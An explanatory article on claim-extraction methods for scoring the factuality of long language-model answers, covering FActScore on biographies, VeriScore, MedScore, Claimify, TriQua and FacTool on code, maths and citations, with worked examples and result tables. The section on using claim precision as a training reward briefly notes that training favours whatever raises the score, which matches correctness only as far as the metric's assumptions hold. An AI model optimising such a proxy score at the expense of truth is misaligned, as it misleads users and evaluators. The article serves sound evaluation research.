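# Claim extraction for reasoning, science and code answers

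## How claim extraction works on biographies

Claim extraction is a method for checking long answers from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so a single verdict on it isn't very informative. Claim extraction splits the answer into short statements, compares each one with a body of evidence, and calculates the share that the evidence supports. Researchers use this score to compare models, and some also use it to train them.

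A *claim* is a statement from an answer that someone could judge true or false. An *atomic fact* is a short claim that contains one piece of information. The *verifier* is the model, program or person that decides whether a claim has support, and the *evidence source* is what the verifier checks claims against, such as Wikipedia or search results. *Claim precision* is the fraction of extracted claims that have support.

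*FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known form of the method, a metric called FActScore that checks biographies against Wikipedia. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) describes this "decompose-then-verify" approach as the dominant one for long texts.

### The procedure

FActScore checks individual pieces of information because whole sentences are too coarse. In the ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues studied, the average sentence held 4.4 pieces of information, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces.

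The model under test receives the prompt "Tell me a bio of" and a name. A program cuts the reply into sentences and passes each one to InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, with examples of sentences correctly split into facts. In one example, a sentence calling a man an American composer, conductor and musical director becomes four facts, one for the nationality and one for each job. For each fact, a search program picks the five best-matching passages from the person's Wikipedia page. Another language model reads the passages and the fact, then answers the question "True or False?"

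One variant also hides the words of the fact one at a time and estimates from Wikipedia text how likely each hidden word is. It accepts the fact only if their average likelihood is high enough and the language model has answered "True".

FActScore splits each sentence on its own. *VeriFact* (2025) criticises it for having no decontextualization step, which would rewrite each claim so that a reader can understand it without the surrounding text. Many facts therefore come out incomplete, with "he" or "she" as their subject. This does limited harm on biographies, because the pronoun nearly always means the person in the prompt and, as *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) explains, the search query combines that person's name with the fact.

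The score of one biography is

f(y) = (1/|A|) × (the number of facts in A that the source supports)

where y is the biography, A is the list of atomic facts in it, and |A| is the length of that list. A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over all the biographies it writes, leaving out prompts that it declines to answer.

Here is a biography invented as an example: "Bridget Moynahan is an American actress and producer. She made her television debut in *Sex and the City* in 1999. Her first feature film was *Serendipity*, released in 2001." The table shows the result of checking it against the Wikipedia text that Min and colleagues reproduce in their instructions to annotators.

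| Atomic fact | Wikipedia text | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bridget Moynahan is American. | "American actress and former model" | supported |
| Bridget Moynahan is an actress. | the same phrase | supported |
| Bridget Moynahan is a producer. | no mention | not supported |
| She made her television debut in *Sex and the City*. | debut in a guest appearance in that series | supported |
| Her television debut was in 1999. | dates the appearance to 1999 | supported |
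| Her first feature film was *Serendipity*. | film debut in *Coyote Ugly* (2000) | not supported |
| *Serendipity* came out in 2001. | lists the film with that year | supported |

Five of the seven facts have support, so f(y) = 5/7, or about 0.71.

A human annotator would have given the Moynahan biography a lower score. Under the instructions, annotators mark a fact "irrelevant" when it merely elaborates on a false one, and the biography includes the release year of *Serendipity* only because of its false statement about her first film. The published human scores count irrelevant facts in the denominator. For ChatGPT, 50.0% supported, 27.5% not supported and 8.3% irrelevant give 50.0/85.8, the reported 58.3%. By that rule, the Moynahan biography scores 4/7, or 0.57. The automatic version has no "irrelevant" label, so it counts the year as supported.

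### Validation against human labels in 2023

Min and colleagues sampled 183 people with Wikipedia pages, from the very obscure to the very famous and from all parts of the world. They collected biographies from InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, a system that searches the web before it answers. Annotators corrected InstructGPT's lists of facts, and a separate group of professional fact-checkers then labelled each fact, for about $4 per biography. Two people independently labelled each fact in a tenth of the material, and they agreed on 88% to 96% of facts, depending on the system.

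The scores were low by present standards. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the least known, and all three systems made more errors later in a biography.

The paper's headline claim for the automatic version is an error rate under 2%. That figure is the gap between two averages, the human score of a system and its automatic score, and it holds only if one picks the best verifier for each system:

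| Who judges the facts | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| ChatGPT, with retrieved passages | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 |
| A small LLaMA model, with passages and the hidden-word check | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |

Neither automatic verifier stays within two points throughout, though both put the three systems in the right order.

A verifier's verdicts on single facts are less reliable than its averages. Min and colleagues measured how well each verifier picks out unsupported facts using F1, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when the verifier misses such facts or raises false alarms. ChatGPT reached 87.5 on InstructGPT's biographies but 65.8 on PerplexityAI's. The LLaMA verifier scored lower on all three systems (83.2, 70.5 and 53.3), but its averages were closer to the human ones for two of them. Its mistakes ran in both directions and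 cancelled out, whereas ChatGPT mostly erred by accepting unsupported facts. An evaluator who only wants to rank models can tolerate errors that cancel out, but one who wants to know which sentence of an answer is wrong needs the individual verdicts to be reliable.

Later reruns support this. Lage and Ostermann rebuilt the pipeline with openly available models and scored ten systems. Their scores correlated with the original ones at over 0.99 but were lower. GPT-4 scored 50.1, down from 73.1 or 59.9, depending on the original verifier. Liu and colleagues rescored 157 of the ChatGPT biographies with much newer models and three ways of splitting the text into claims. For individual biographies, the automatic scores mostly correlated with the human ones at close to 0.9 and differed from them by 8 to 10 percentage points on average. The under-2% figure from 2023 therefore applies to a large batch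 of biographies, and the score for any single biography is much less accurate.

The prompts are still in use. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the model o3 listed the relevant claims in each biography and checked them on the web in batches of ten, with access to the full answer. In the accompanying chart, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, gpt-5-thinking gets 1.0% of claims wrong. This figure is not directly comparable with ChatGPT's 58.3%, because the evidence source, the extractor and the verifier have all changed.

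### What the score assumes

Min and colleagues state three assumptions: whether the source supports a fact is not open to debate, every fact counts equally, and the source does not contradict itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these assumptions hold reasonably well there.

Biographies are full of dates, jobs, prizes and places, which usually leave little to argue about. Overall agreement between annotators was about 91%, and about 70% of the disagreements were over debatable cases rather than careless mistakes. For example, Wikipedia's article on Gerhard Fischer has "inventor" in its title, but according to its text somebody else had invented the metal detector decades before him.

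Wikipedia is also fairly consistent, although its pages gave two different starting years for Tim Fischer's term as Australian ambassador to the Holy See. Its coverage is incomplete, however. Min and colleagues took 30 of ChatGPT's claims about little-known people that Wikipedia didn't support, searched the wider web for them, and found that three were true.

Giving every claim equal weight is harder to defend, even for biographies. One of the paper's examples is a high-precision biography of Mary I of England that describes how she lost her place in the succession but not how she regained it and became queen. The formula has no term for what an answer leaves out. But the claims in a biography are at least roughly comparable, and an error in one, such as a film title, does not make another, such as the birthplace, wrong.

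That last remark also assumes something not on the list, that a verifier can judge each fact without the others. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, call this "independent factuality". They allow that it may be appropriate for recalling facts, as in a biography, but reject it for reasoning. When they tried to map which statements in FActScore biographies depend on which, the maps were "nonsensical".

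Claim extraction can fail even on a biography, because a list of true facts can add up to a false account. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) give the example of a text about "Dick Hanley" that combines the birth year of a swimmer (1936) with the death year of a man from American football (1970). Wikipedia supports every fact in the text, so it scores 100%, although the person it describes never existed. Their remedy is to group the facts that a reader would take to be about one person and check the whole group against one person's page. This lowered the scores of the Llama and Tulu models they tested by 8 to 16%. They deliberately chose 500 names that each belong to several people, and search results that could mix those people up, so the drop is not an estimate for ordinary biographies.

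A milder form of dependence is that facts about the same subject tend to be right or wrong together. *It's All Training* (2026), which applies the FActScore protocol to answers about the subjects of 500 Wikipedia articles, therefore computes its margins of error by resampling whole subjects instead of single facts.

### From score to reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a prompt, a program gives each answer a score, called the *reward*, and training makes the kinds of answer with high rewards more likely. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a baseline method that uses claim precision as the reward. The program extracts the claims from an answer, the verifier checks them, and the reward is the share of claims that are supported. Training then favours whatever raises that share, which matches correctness only as far as the assumptions hold.

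### A technical answer

Suppose a programmer asks why a queue is slow and gets this invented reply:

> Calling `pop(0)` on a Python list removes the first item and shifts every other item one place to the left, so the time to empty a list this way grows with the square of its length. With 100,000 items it took 0.9 seconds. `collections.deque` is a better choice for this.

The sentence about `pop(0)` is the closest to a biographical fact, because a verifier can look it up. The reference page in CPython's *Add a page detailing the time complexity of operations on built-in types* describes exactly this shifting. But the page cautions that implementations of Python other than CPython, the standard one, may perform differently. Whether the page supports a sentence about "Python" therefore depends on how strict the verifier is, which slightly weakens the assumption that support is beyond debate.

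The sentence about the square of the length is an inference, and it does not fit well with the assumption of independence. Removing the first of n items moves n − 1 others, the next removal moves n − 2, and so on down to zero, for a total of n(n − 1)/2 moves. For 100,000 items that is about five billion. The conclusion follows only if each removal shifts the remaining items. In CPython, using `del` to delete from the front of a `bytearray`, another Python type, only advances a marker to the new start, so the same reasoning would give a wrong answer. The verifier also can't tell what "this way" means once the sentence is taken out of the reply.

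The measured time makes it harder to assume that the source agrees with itself. In a mailing-list exchange, *list.pop(0) vs. collections.dequeue*, Howell (2010) quotes timings by Arnaud Delobelle, who needed 1.85 seconds to empty a list of 100,000 items from the front and 0.02 seconds for a deque. Both his 1.85 seconds and the 0.9 seconds can be right, because the time depends on the computer and the version of Python. To check the 0.9 seconds, a verifier needs the record of the run that produced it, which no encyclopedia contains.

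"Use `collections.deque` instead" is an instruction, so it is neither true nor false. An extractor can drop it or turn it into a claim, for example that a deque is faster at removing items from the front, which Delobelle's timings support. But whether the programmer should switch also depends on what else the program does with the list. Weighting all claims equally is a bigger problem. The programmer will act on the advice, yet it counts for a quarter of the score, the same as the timing. A reply gets 0.75 whether its only error is in the timing or the advice.

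## Long answers to general and medical questions: VeriScore and MedScore

Most questions people ask chatbots don't call for a biography. An answer about why beets stain or what to do about a sore ankle contains explanations, comparisons and advice as well as facts. VeriScore and MedScore adapt claim extraction to such answers. VeriScore, a metric for long answers in general, extracts only statements that can be checked against evidence, and skips advice. MedScore, a method for answers to patients, rewrites advice as statements and extracts those too.

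### What goes wrong when everything becomes a claim

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, 2024) extends FActScore to other topics. It splits the text with FActScore's prompt, rewrites each claim to replace vague references, drops claims it judges irrelevant, and checks the rest with Google Search. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) argues that both methods penalise answers unfairly because they assume that evidence could support or refute every claim.

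One of their examples is an answer that compares betacyanin, the red pigment in beets, to a superhero cape. The comparison may help the reader, but no web page will confirm it, so it counts as an unsupported claim. Invented examples and hypothetical cases count as unsupported for the same reason. An answer with eight true factual claims and two such comparisons would score 0.8 although nothing in it is false.

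Other sentences are factual but lose their meaning when a program splits them. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence stating that the impeachment of US president Andrew Johnson set a precedent that impeachment is for clear cases of serious misconduct, not political disagreements. A splitter might produce "Andrew Johnson faced impeachment" and "Impeachment is for serious misconduct". History books support the first claim, but the second is an opinion about how impeachment ought to work. Neither includes the sentence's main point, that Johnson's impeachment set the precedent.

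### How VeriScore works

Song and colleagues define verifiable claims as ones that "describe a single event or state with all necessary modifiers". Modifiers are details, such as time and place, that help identify something in the real world. An event is a change, such as Jensen Huang founding NVIDIA in California in 1993. A state is a lasting condition, such as Westborough being a town in Massachusetts. VeriScore keeps the founding of NVIDIA, its year and its place in one claim, while FActScore is meant to separate them.

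A language model extracts claims from the answer one sentence at a time. Its input begins with the user's question, followed by the sentence between two markers, with up to three sentences before it and one after it. The model takes claims only from the marked sentence and uses the surrounding text to fill in names and other references, which makes SAFE's separate rewriting step unnecessary. The prompt tells the model to ignore advice, fiction and subjective opinions, so some sentences yield no claims.

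The program then searches Google for each claim and collects the titles, snippets and links of up to ten results. Another model compares the claim with these results and labels it "supported" only if they back every part of it and contradict none. The original scheme also had the labels "contradicted" and "inconclusive", but annotators found so few contradictions that Song and colleagues merged the two into "unsupported".

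The last step is the score. Under FActScore's formula, an answer consisting of one true sentence gets full marks. SAFE introduced a metric called F1@K that also rewards an answer for containing enough information, and VeriScore adopts it. If C is the list of extracted claims and S is the number of them that have support, then

P = S/|C|

R = min(S/K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR/(P + R)

with a score of 0 if S is 0. P is the precision and R stands for recall, the share of the expected information that the answer supplies. K is the number of supported claims that earns full recall. Song and colleagues set K separately for each type of task, as the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they compare. A model's VeriScore for a task is its average F1@K over the answers.

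On ELI5, a set of questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, K is 21. An answer with 12 claims, 9 of them supported, has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 9/21, so its score is 0.55. An answer with 30 claims, 21 of them supported, has a lower precision (0.70) but full recall, so its score is 0.82.

The choice of K can therefore matter as much as the truth of the claims. *HalluLens* (2025) reports results on LongFact, the question set that accompanies SAFE. GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with K at 64 and 66.4 with K at 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of the models tested, 92.8, but scored 73.5 with K at 64. When K is a median, a model's score also depends on which other models are compared, since adding models that write longer answers can raise K for all of them.

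Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1@K favours long answers and say it is debatable whether longer is always better. In their results, one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo averages 43.5 and another 56.0. They attribute the gap to length, as the lower-scoring version writes about 9 sentences per answer and the other about 16. Any supported claim counts towards K, even if the user didn't need it.

### Human checks of the claims and verdicts

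To test the extraction step, Song and colleagues took 15 texts from each of eight sources, including Reddit posts, Wikipedia articles, short stories and biographies. Three people compared the claims that VeriScore and SAFE extracted from each text, and chose the list with the most verifiable and the least unverifiable content. They preferred SAFE's list in 26 of 360 judgments, 19 of them only marginally.

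The raters objected to claims from SAFE such as "3.2 is a number" and "My grandpa assembled a TV". They also objected to overlapping claims. For example, SAFE extracted four claims about Longwood House from one sentence, beginning with the claim that it is a place and ending with the claim that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world. Overlap distorts a score because one mistake or correct detail counts several times.

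The test was somewhat biased towards VeriScore. To save time and money, Song and colleagues left out SAFE's relevance check, which might have removed some of the trivial claims, though they had found that it also removes verifiable ones. Still, the check alone could hardly have closed so large a gap, and the raters clearly preferred VeriScore even on biographies, which FActScore's prompt was written for.

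VeriScore's verdicts are harder to interpret than its claims. Annotators compared 320 claims with the search results and found that the results supported 55%, contradicted 2.8%, and were inconclusive for the remaining 42%. "Unsupported" therefore usually means that the results neither supported nor contradicted the claim. One inconclusive example was the claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. None of the results mentioned both the era and stuffed tigers.

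Part of the difficulty is that claims from explanations are longer. In samples of 200, FActScore's claims averaged 7 words and claims from ELI5 answers averaged 12. Splitting them further doesn't always help. For example, one claim is that Chuck Norris's victory at a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A source can confirm the victory and the reputation without confirming that the victory solidified the reputation. Song and colleagues could not decide whether this sentence describes one state or several, and they describe their definition of a verifiable claim as a working definition.

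### Claim counts and scores by task

The number of verifiable claims per sentence varies widely with the task. It was 0.03 for short stories by GPT-4, which suggests that the extractor does skip fiction. The table gives this number for six other tasks, also measured on GPT-4's answers, and the VeriScores of three of the sixteen models that Song and colleagues compared.

| Task | Claims per sentence | K | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet | Qwen1.5-1.8B |
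|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a passage from a recent non-fiction book | 2.31 | 24 | 70.9 | 59.3 | 52.6 |
| LongFact questions | 2.24 | 32 | 86.7 | 80.7 | 70.3 |
| Biographies | 2.08 | 26 | 56.7 | 37.6 | 14.1 |
| History questions from Reddit | 1.90 | 21 | 61.4 | 40.7 | 45.2 |
| ELI5 | 1.71 | 21 | 71.7 | 56.2 | 57.9 |
| Ordinary requests to ChatGPT | 0.92 | 11 | 51.5 | 51.7 | 49.2 |

Qwen1.5-1.8B, a very small model, scores far below Claude 3 Sonnet on biographies but slightly above it on ELI5 and the history questions. A ranking based on biographies would not have predicted this. Biographies of obscure people require rare facts that a small model is unlikely to know, whereas explanations can be written from common knowledge. Answer length may also affect the scores because of how F1@K works. With only 50 answers per task, gaps of a point or two are not reliable.

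Running VeriScore on 400 GPT-4o answers with prompted OpenAI models cost $1,038, so Song and colleagues trained two small open models to extract and check claims more cheaply. This makes VeriScore practical on a large scale, and researchers have since used it as a training reward.

### Medical answers

A typical piece of advice to a patient might be "If the pain gets worse, you should call a doctor." A program that splits this sentence in FActScore's manner may produce "The pain gets worse" and "You should call a doctor". The first was only a supposition in the original answer, and the second has lost its condition, so it now applies to every patient.

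In *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) found this error in practice. They gave GPT-4o-mini FActScore's prompt and a sentence about what doctors may recommend if a patient's tests are rare or uncommon. The output included "The tests are rare", "The tests are uncommon" and "They may recommend that you see a specialist". A verifier can't tell which tests these are, and the recommendation now seems to apply to all tests.

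MedScore changes the extraction step. Its prompt contains detailed rules and eight worked examples, and the model sees each sentence together with its context. The rules treat three kinds of content differently from FActScore:

- A condition stays in the same claim as the advice that depends on it.
- An instruction such as "Take ibuprofen for your pain" becomes a declarative statement, because medical reference works consist of statements and the verifier has to compare the two.
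- Bedside manner, such as "Your pain can be very tiring", yields no claim. Neither do reports of events, such as "I spoke with your doctor", which no medical text could confirm.

Huang and colleagues tested MedScore on two datasets. For AskDocsAI, they selected 300 questions from a Reddit forum where verified doctors reply to the public. A large Llama model then added explanations and expressions of empathy to each doctor's reply, under instructions to leave the recommendations unchanged. PUMA contains 10,067 answers to 3,195 health questions on Yahoo! Answers. Its answers are generally shorter and of lower quality, and doctors did not write them. PUMA is the fairer test of whether MedScore works on other data, because Huang and colleagues developed the method on AskDocsAI.

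The table compares the extraction methods, using the same approach to verification for each. A claim counts as valid if the annotators did not find it unverifiable, invented, incomplete, in the wrong grammatical form, unclear without its context, or redundant.

| | FActScore | VeriScore | MedScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims from three AskDocsAI answers | 75 | 10 | 39 |
| Valid claims among them | 14 (18.7%) | 9 (90%) | 28 (71.8%) |
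| Claims per answer, all of AskDocsAI | 28.6 | 3.9 | 13.6 |
| AskDocsAI answers with no claims | 0% | 14.7% | 0% |
| PUMA answers with no claims | 0% | 53.7% | 10.1% |

VeriScore has the highest share of valid claims, but it found only 9, while MedScore found 28. VeriScore's rule against extracting advice probably explains much of the gap, since advice is a large part of what doctors write. FActScore produces many claims, but of the 75 that the annotators read, 21 were impossible to verify, 21 were unclear without their context and 17 were incomplete.

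These percentages come from only three answers, so they show the direction of the differences much better than their size. The counts of answers without claims are more reliable because they come from whole datasets. Huang and colleagues treat an empty list of claims as an omission because, they say, nearly every doctor's reply contains something checkable. This is reasonable for AskDocsAI but less certain for PUMA, where some answers may contain no medical information.

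Filtering the claims afterwards helped little. Huang and colleagues ran MedScore's output through Core, a program that removes duplicate and unfaithful claims. Core cut the 39 claims to 26, but 9 of the 13 it removed were valid, so the share of valid claims rose only from 71.8% to 73.1%.

### How much the splitting method changes a score

The same answer can get a different score if it is split into a different list of claims. The clearest early measurements of this effect come from biographies. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) took biographies of 500 people written by each of 12 models and varied only the method of splitting them into claims. Most of the methods prompted a language model with different instructions or examples. One used a grammar parser, a program that analyses sentence structure, and had a language model turn the parser's output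 into sentences.

Averaged over the 12 models, the FActScore ranged from 24.1% to 35.3% depending on the extraction method. The parser gave the lowest score, and the prompted methods ranged only from 33.0% to 35.3%. The finest of the prompted methods produced 43.5 claims per biography and the coarsest 20.2, but both gave an average score of 33.0%. The differences could be larger for individual models, such as GPT-4, which scored between 51.1% and 56.1% with the prompted methods.

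With the parser, GPT-4 scored 35.6% and fell from first place to third, behind ChatGPT and one of the Alpaca models. The parser produced claims such as "Rights are civil" and "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". The original sentences supported only 86% of its claims, compared with 94% to 98% for the prompted methods. FActScore counts all such errors against the model that wrote the text. Wanner and colleagues therefore recommend first deleting any claim that its original sentence does not support.

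How context is handled can matter more than how the text is split. In a second experiment on the same biographies, *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) reports an average of 33.0% when the verifier saw the bare claims, 46.0% when a model first rewrote the claims to stand alone, and 61.5% when the model rewrote whole sentences before splitting them and the verifier saw the rewritten sentence next to each claim.

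The highest of these figures is not necessarily the most accurate, because splitting a rewritten sentence can repeat the same background fact in several claims, which inflates the score. Rewriting can also change what is being checked. For example, "He was a director" may become "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director", so the verifier has to judge the decade as well as the job. For medical answers, Huang and colleagues also report that scores vary significantly with the splitting method, the evidence source and the model.

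### Two ways to keep the context: Claimify and TriQua

Claimify, a method from Microsoft Research, extracts a claim only when its meaning can be determined with confidence. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes three stages. A language model first removes unverifiable content from each sentence. It then looks for ambiguity and discards the whole sentence if the question and surrounding text don't resolve it. Finally, it splits what remains into claims. None of the three models tested discarded more than 5.4% of sentences as ambiguous.

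Claimify usually puts context from outside the sentence in square brackets. For a question about celebrities' views on the Middle East, "John has called for peace" can become "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". The brackets show the verifier which words the extractor inferred, since those are less reliable than the rest.

Metropolitansky and Larson also propose a test of whether a claim has lost too much context. They compare the claim with a version that contains as much context as possible, collect evidence for each, and check whether the verdict changes. In one example, the claim "John Smith supports government regulations" comes from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. A verifier might find that Smith opposes regulation of AI and reject the claim, although the sentence was accurate. By contrast, a claim that "the court" stopped the Florida recount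 and so helped to secure Bush's presidency needs no further detail, because only one court fits. By their own measures, including this test, Claimify outperformed VeriScore, SAFE and three other methods.

A lost condition is a different kind of error from a lost detail. If Smith supports regulations on a certain podcast, it follows that he supports some regulations, so the shorter claim is vague but still true. But "You should call a doctor" does not follow from "If the pain gets worse, you should call a doctor". The full sentence can be good advice even for a patient whose pain is fading and who has no reason to call. The shorter version therefore fails Metropolitansky and Larson's entailment criterion, which requires extracted claims to be true if the original text is true.

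TriQua, from August 2026, tries to keep a claim's context without rejecting the whole claim over one wrong detail. Liu and colleagues represent a claim as a base triple of subject, relation and object, plus any number of qualifiers, such as a time, a place or a constraint. In their example, the base triple is that France has a population of 64.5 million, one qualifier gives the year as 2026, and another excludes the overseas departments. The verifier reads the whole structure and marks the parts that are wrong.

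TriQua counts the base triple and each qualifier as separate units, and its score is the share of distinct units that are supported. If only the year in the population claim were wrong, TriQua would score the claim 2/3 and VeriScore would score it 0. When Liu and colleagues rescored ChatGPT's biographies, TriQua's scores were on average less than one percentage point closer to the human scores than VeriScore's were, and biographies contain few of the qualifying conditions that matter in medicine.

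Partial credit also seems ill-suited to those conditions. Suppose an answer recommends ibuprofen to people with an active stomach ulcer, for whom it can be dangerous. If the verifier accepts the recommendation and marks only the condition as wrong, the advice gets half credit. That is reasonable when an answer names the right prize but the wrong year, but here the two parts are harmful only in combination.

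### What it would mean for an instruction to be true

The methods differ on whether to include instructions in the list of claims. VeriScore instructs its extractor to ignore advice. Factcheck-GPT, one of the systems that Metropolitansky and Larson compare with Claimify, classes commands as non-claims. If advice isn't scored, an answer that recommends the wrong drug can still get a perfect score.

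If an extractor rewrites an instruction as a statement, it has to choose among several possible ones. An invented example is the advice "If your ankle still hurts tomorrow, take ibuprofen." The extractor could write that ibuprofen relieves the pain of a sprained ankle, which medical literature can confirm or refute. It could write that doctors commonly recommend ibuprofen for that purpose, which a treatment guideline can settle. It could also make the stronger claim that this patient should take ibuprofen. That depends on the patient's other illnesses and medicines, and on how much risk the patient would accept for less pain, which no reference work contains.

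The verifier has to judge whether continued pain is a good reason to take the drug. It can do so only if the condition and the action are in the same claim, as MedScore's rules require. It doesn't need to check the condition itself, because nobody knows whether the ankle will hurt tomorrow and the advice can be sound either way.

Even then, the verdict depends on the evidence the verifier is given. Huang and colleagues tried three sources: a model's own knowledge, passages from medical literature, and the doctor's original reply. They removed Wikipedia from the literature because searches sometimes returned the plots of medical television dramas. When the verifier uses the literature, it receives the claim and five passages, but not the patient's question. If the patient mentioned an ulcer in the question but the claim omits it, "Ibuprofen relieves ankle pain" would still be supported.

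The doctor's reply fills part of this gap, because the doctor had read the question. But comparing an answer with that reply measures agreement with one doctor, and the verifier may reject sound advice that the doctor did not give. This comparison is also possible only for AskDocsAI, where every answer has a doctor's reply.

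## A different kind of claim for each task: FacTool on code, arithmetic and citations

VeriScore and MedScore change which sentences yield claims, but their claims are still sentences. FacTool, an earlier system, uses a different kind of claim for each task. A claim can be a whole program, a single calculation, or the details of one cited paper. *FACTOOL* (Chern, Chern and colleagues, 2023) broadens the definition of factuality so that evidence can come from a knowledge base, the rules of arithmetic, or running code, which allows one pipeline to be used for four tasks.

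### Definitions and checks

FacTool's pipeline has five steps. A language model extracts the claims and turns each one into queries. A tool runs the queries, the program collects the results as evidence, and a final step compares the claim with the evidence and labels it true or false. ChatGPT extracts the claims in every test except the code one, where the whole answer is the claim. Either ChatGPT or GPT-4 handles the later steps that need a model.

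| Task | Claim | Evidence source | When the claim counts as true |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | a fact in fewer than 15 words | Google Search | a model judges that the results support it |
| Code | a whole code snippet | other programs written for the same problem | its output matches the majority on every test input |
| Maths | one arithmetic operation and its result | Python | the operation gives that result |
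| Literature reviews | title, year and authors of one paper | Google Scholar | title and year match exactly, and the real author list includes the authors named |

To check a program without human-supplied tests or answers, the model writes three test inputs and three new solutions to the same problem. FacTool runs every solution on every input and treats the most common output for each input as correct. The program passes if it produces that output each time.

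One problem is to count how often the digit 7 appears in the numbers below n that are divisible by 11 or 13. ChatGPT's program counted the numbers that contain a 7, so it counted 77 once instead of twice. For n = 100 it returned 2, but the correct answer is 3. When ChatGPT also wrote the three candidate solutions, two of them contained the same mistake and the program passed. When GPT-4 wrote them, all three returned 3 and the program failed.

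For maths, FacTool prompts a model to extract operations between known numbers and exclude anything with a variable. A model then writes short Python code that compares the calculation with the result in the solution. For "23 × 4319216 = 99305768", the code prints "False" because the product is 99,341,968. FacTool labels the whole solution true if every calculation is true, and false otherwise.

For a citation, the program searches Google Scholar for the title and takes the first result, on the assumption that a real paper will appear at the top. In one example, ChatGPT attributed "The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Employment" to Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019). The citation failed because both the authors and the year were wrong.

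### Results in 2023

Chern and colleagues tested FacTool's accuracy on answers written by ChatGPT. The coding tasks came from HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python exercises. The maths problems came from GSM-Hard, which takes grade-school word problems and replaces their numbers with larger ones. ChatGPT solved 47 of the 100 problems, and 38 of the 284 calculations in its solutions were false. Its 100 literature reviews contained 186 citations, of which 33 were correct.

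The table shows the results with GPT-4 as the model used for the checks. The last column gives its results when it judged the same answers without tools, after seeing three examples.

| Task | Answers | Claims | Claim-level F1 | Response-level F1 | Response-level F1 without tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 50 | 233 | 89.09 | 71.79 | 57.14 |
| Code | 164 | 164 | 92.11 | 92.11 | 85.26 |
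| Maths | 100 | 284 | 98.97 | 80.36 | 70.59 |
| Literature reviews | 100 | 186 | 95.24 | 94.74 | 21.54 |

F1 here measures how well the checker picks out correct items. It combines precision, the share of accepted items that are correct, with recall, the share of correct items that the checker accepts. This precision describes the checker, unlike claim precision, which scores an answer.

Tools helped most with citations. Without them, only 23% of the citations that GPT-4 accepted were correct. With Google Scholar, FacTool accepted 30 of the 33 correct citations and none of the false ones.

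The claim-level scores don't count claims that ChatGPT failed to extract. Chern and colleagues tested the extraction step separately, but on text summaries, so the results are weak evidence of how well it works on a mathematical solution.

### Correct calculations in wrong solutions

Maths has the highest claim-level score and also the largest gap between the two levels. The counts behind the gap follow from the published percentages. At the response level, recall was 95.74% and precision was 69.23%. Since 47 solutions were correct,

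0.9574 × 47 = 45 correct solutions passed

45 / 0.6923 = 65 solutions passed in total

65 − 45 = 20 wrong solutions passed

FacTool therefore caught 33 of the 53 wrong solutions and missed 20. Almost a third of the solutions it approved were wrong.

FacTool checked single calculations almost perfectly. It accepted 241 of the 246 true calculations and rejected all 38 false ones, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 97.97%. One false calculation is enough to fail a solution, so the 20 wrong solutions that passed had no false calculation among their extracted claims. Even with perfect verdicts on every claim, FacTool would have accepted at least those 20 wrong solutions and at most 47 correct ones, so its response-level F1 could not have risen above 82.5.

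Chern and colleagues give an example of such a solution. Kylar wants to buy 5,364,765 glasses. One glass costs $5, but every second glass costs only 60% of that price, or $3. He therefore pays $5 for 2,682,383 glasses and $3 for the other 2,682,382, a total of $21,459,061.

ChatGPT began well. It called the number of full-price glasses x and wrote the total cost as

5x + 3(5,364,765 − x) = 2x + 16,094,295

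ChatGPT should then have worked out x from the rule about every second glass. Instead, it replaced the total cost with 5,364,765 × 5 = 26,823,825, the price of all the glasses without any discount. Solving for x then gave 5,364,765, meaning every glass was full price, and the final answer was $26,823,825.

The multiplication and the algebra that follows it are correct, but the solution wrongly uses the product as the total cost. FacTool accepted every calculation it extracted, so claim precision would be 100% even though the answer is more than $5 million too high. Some of those calculations contained variables, which the prompt should have excluded. To check that 2x equals 10,729,530, FacTool's Python code set x to 5,364,765, the wrong value from the solution itself.

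Chern and colleagues define a maths claim as factual if it follows the rules of calculation, but a whole solution as factual if it addresses the problem. FacTool infers whether a solution is factual from whether its claims are, which works only if every wrong solution contains a wrong calculation.

In all five claim-level errors, FacTool rejected a correct calculation. One was 60,444,034 / 12 = 5,037,002.83, which is correct to two decimal places. The Python code required the two sides to agree to within a billionth, so it printed "False". For another calculation, the code allowed a difference of 0.01, which would have been enough here. The model chose a new tolerance each time it wrote a check, and the claim did not specify how much rounding was acceptable.

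### Programs judged by majority vote

Code has no gap between the two levels because the whole program is one claim, but a verdict of "false" doesn't show which line is wrong. The published percentages imply that about 12 wrong programs passed when GPT-4 wrote the tests and candidate solutions, and about 24 when ChatGPT wrote them.

Some incorrect code passed because the test inputs were too similar. One exercise asks for a function that counts the vowels in a word. ChatGPT's function did not count capital vowels, while the candidate solutions did. The three test inputs were "encyclopedia", "rhythm" and "beautiful", none of which has a capital vowel that would have exposed the difference.

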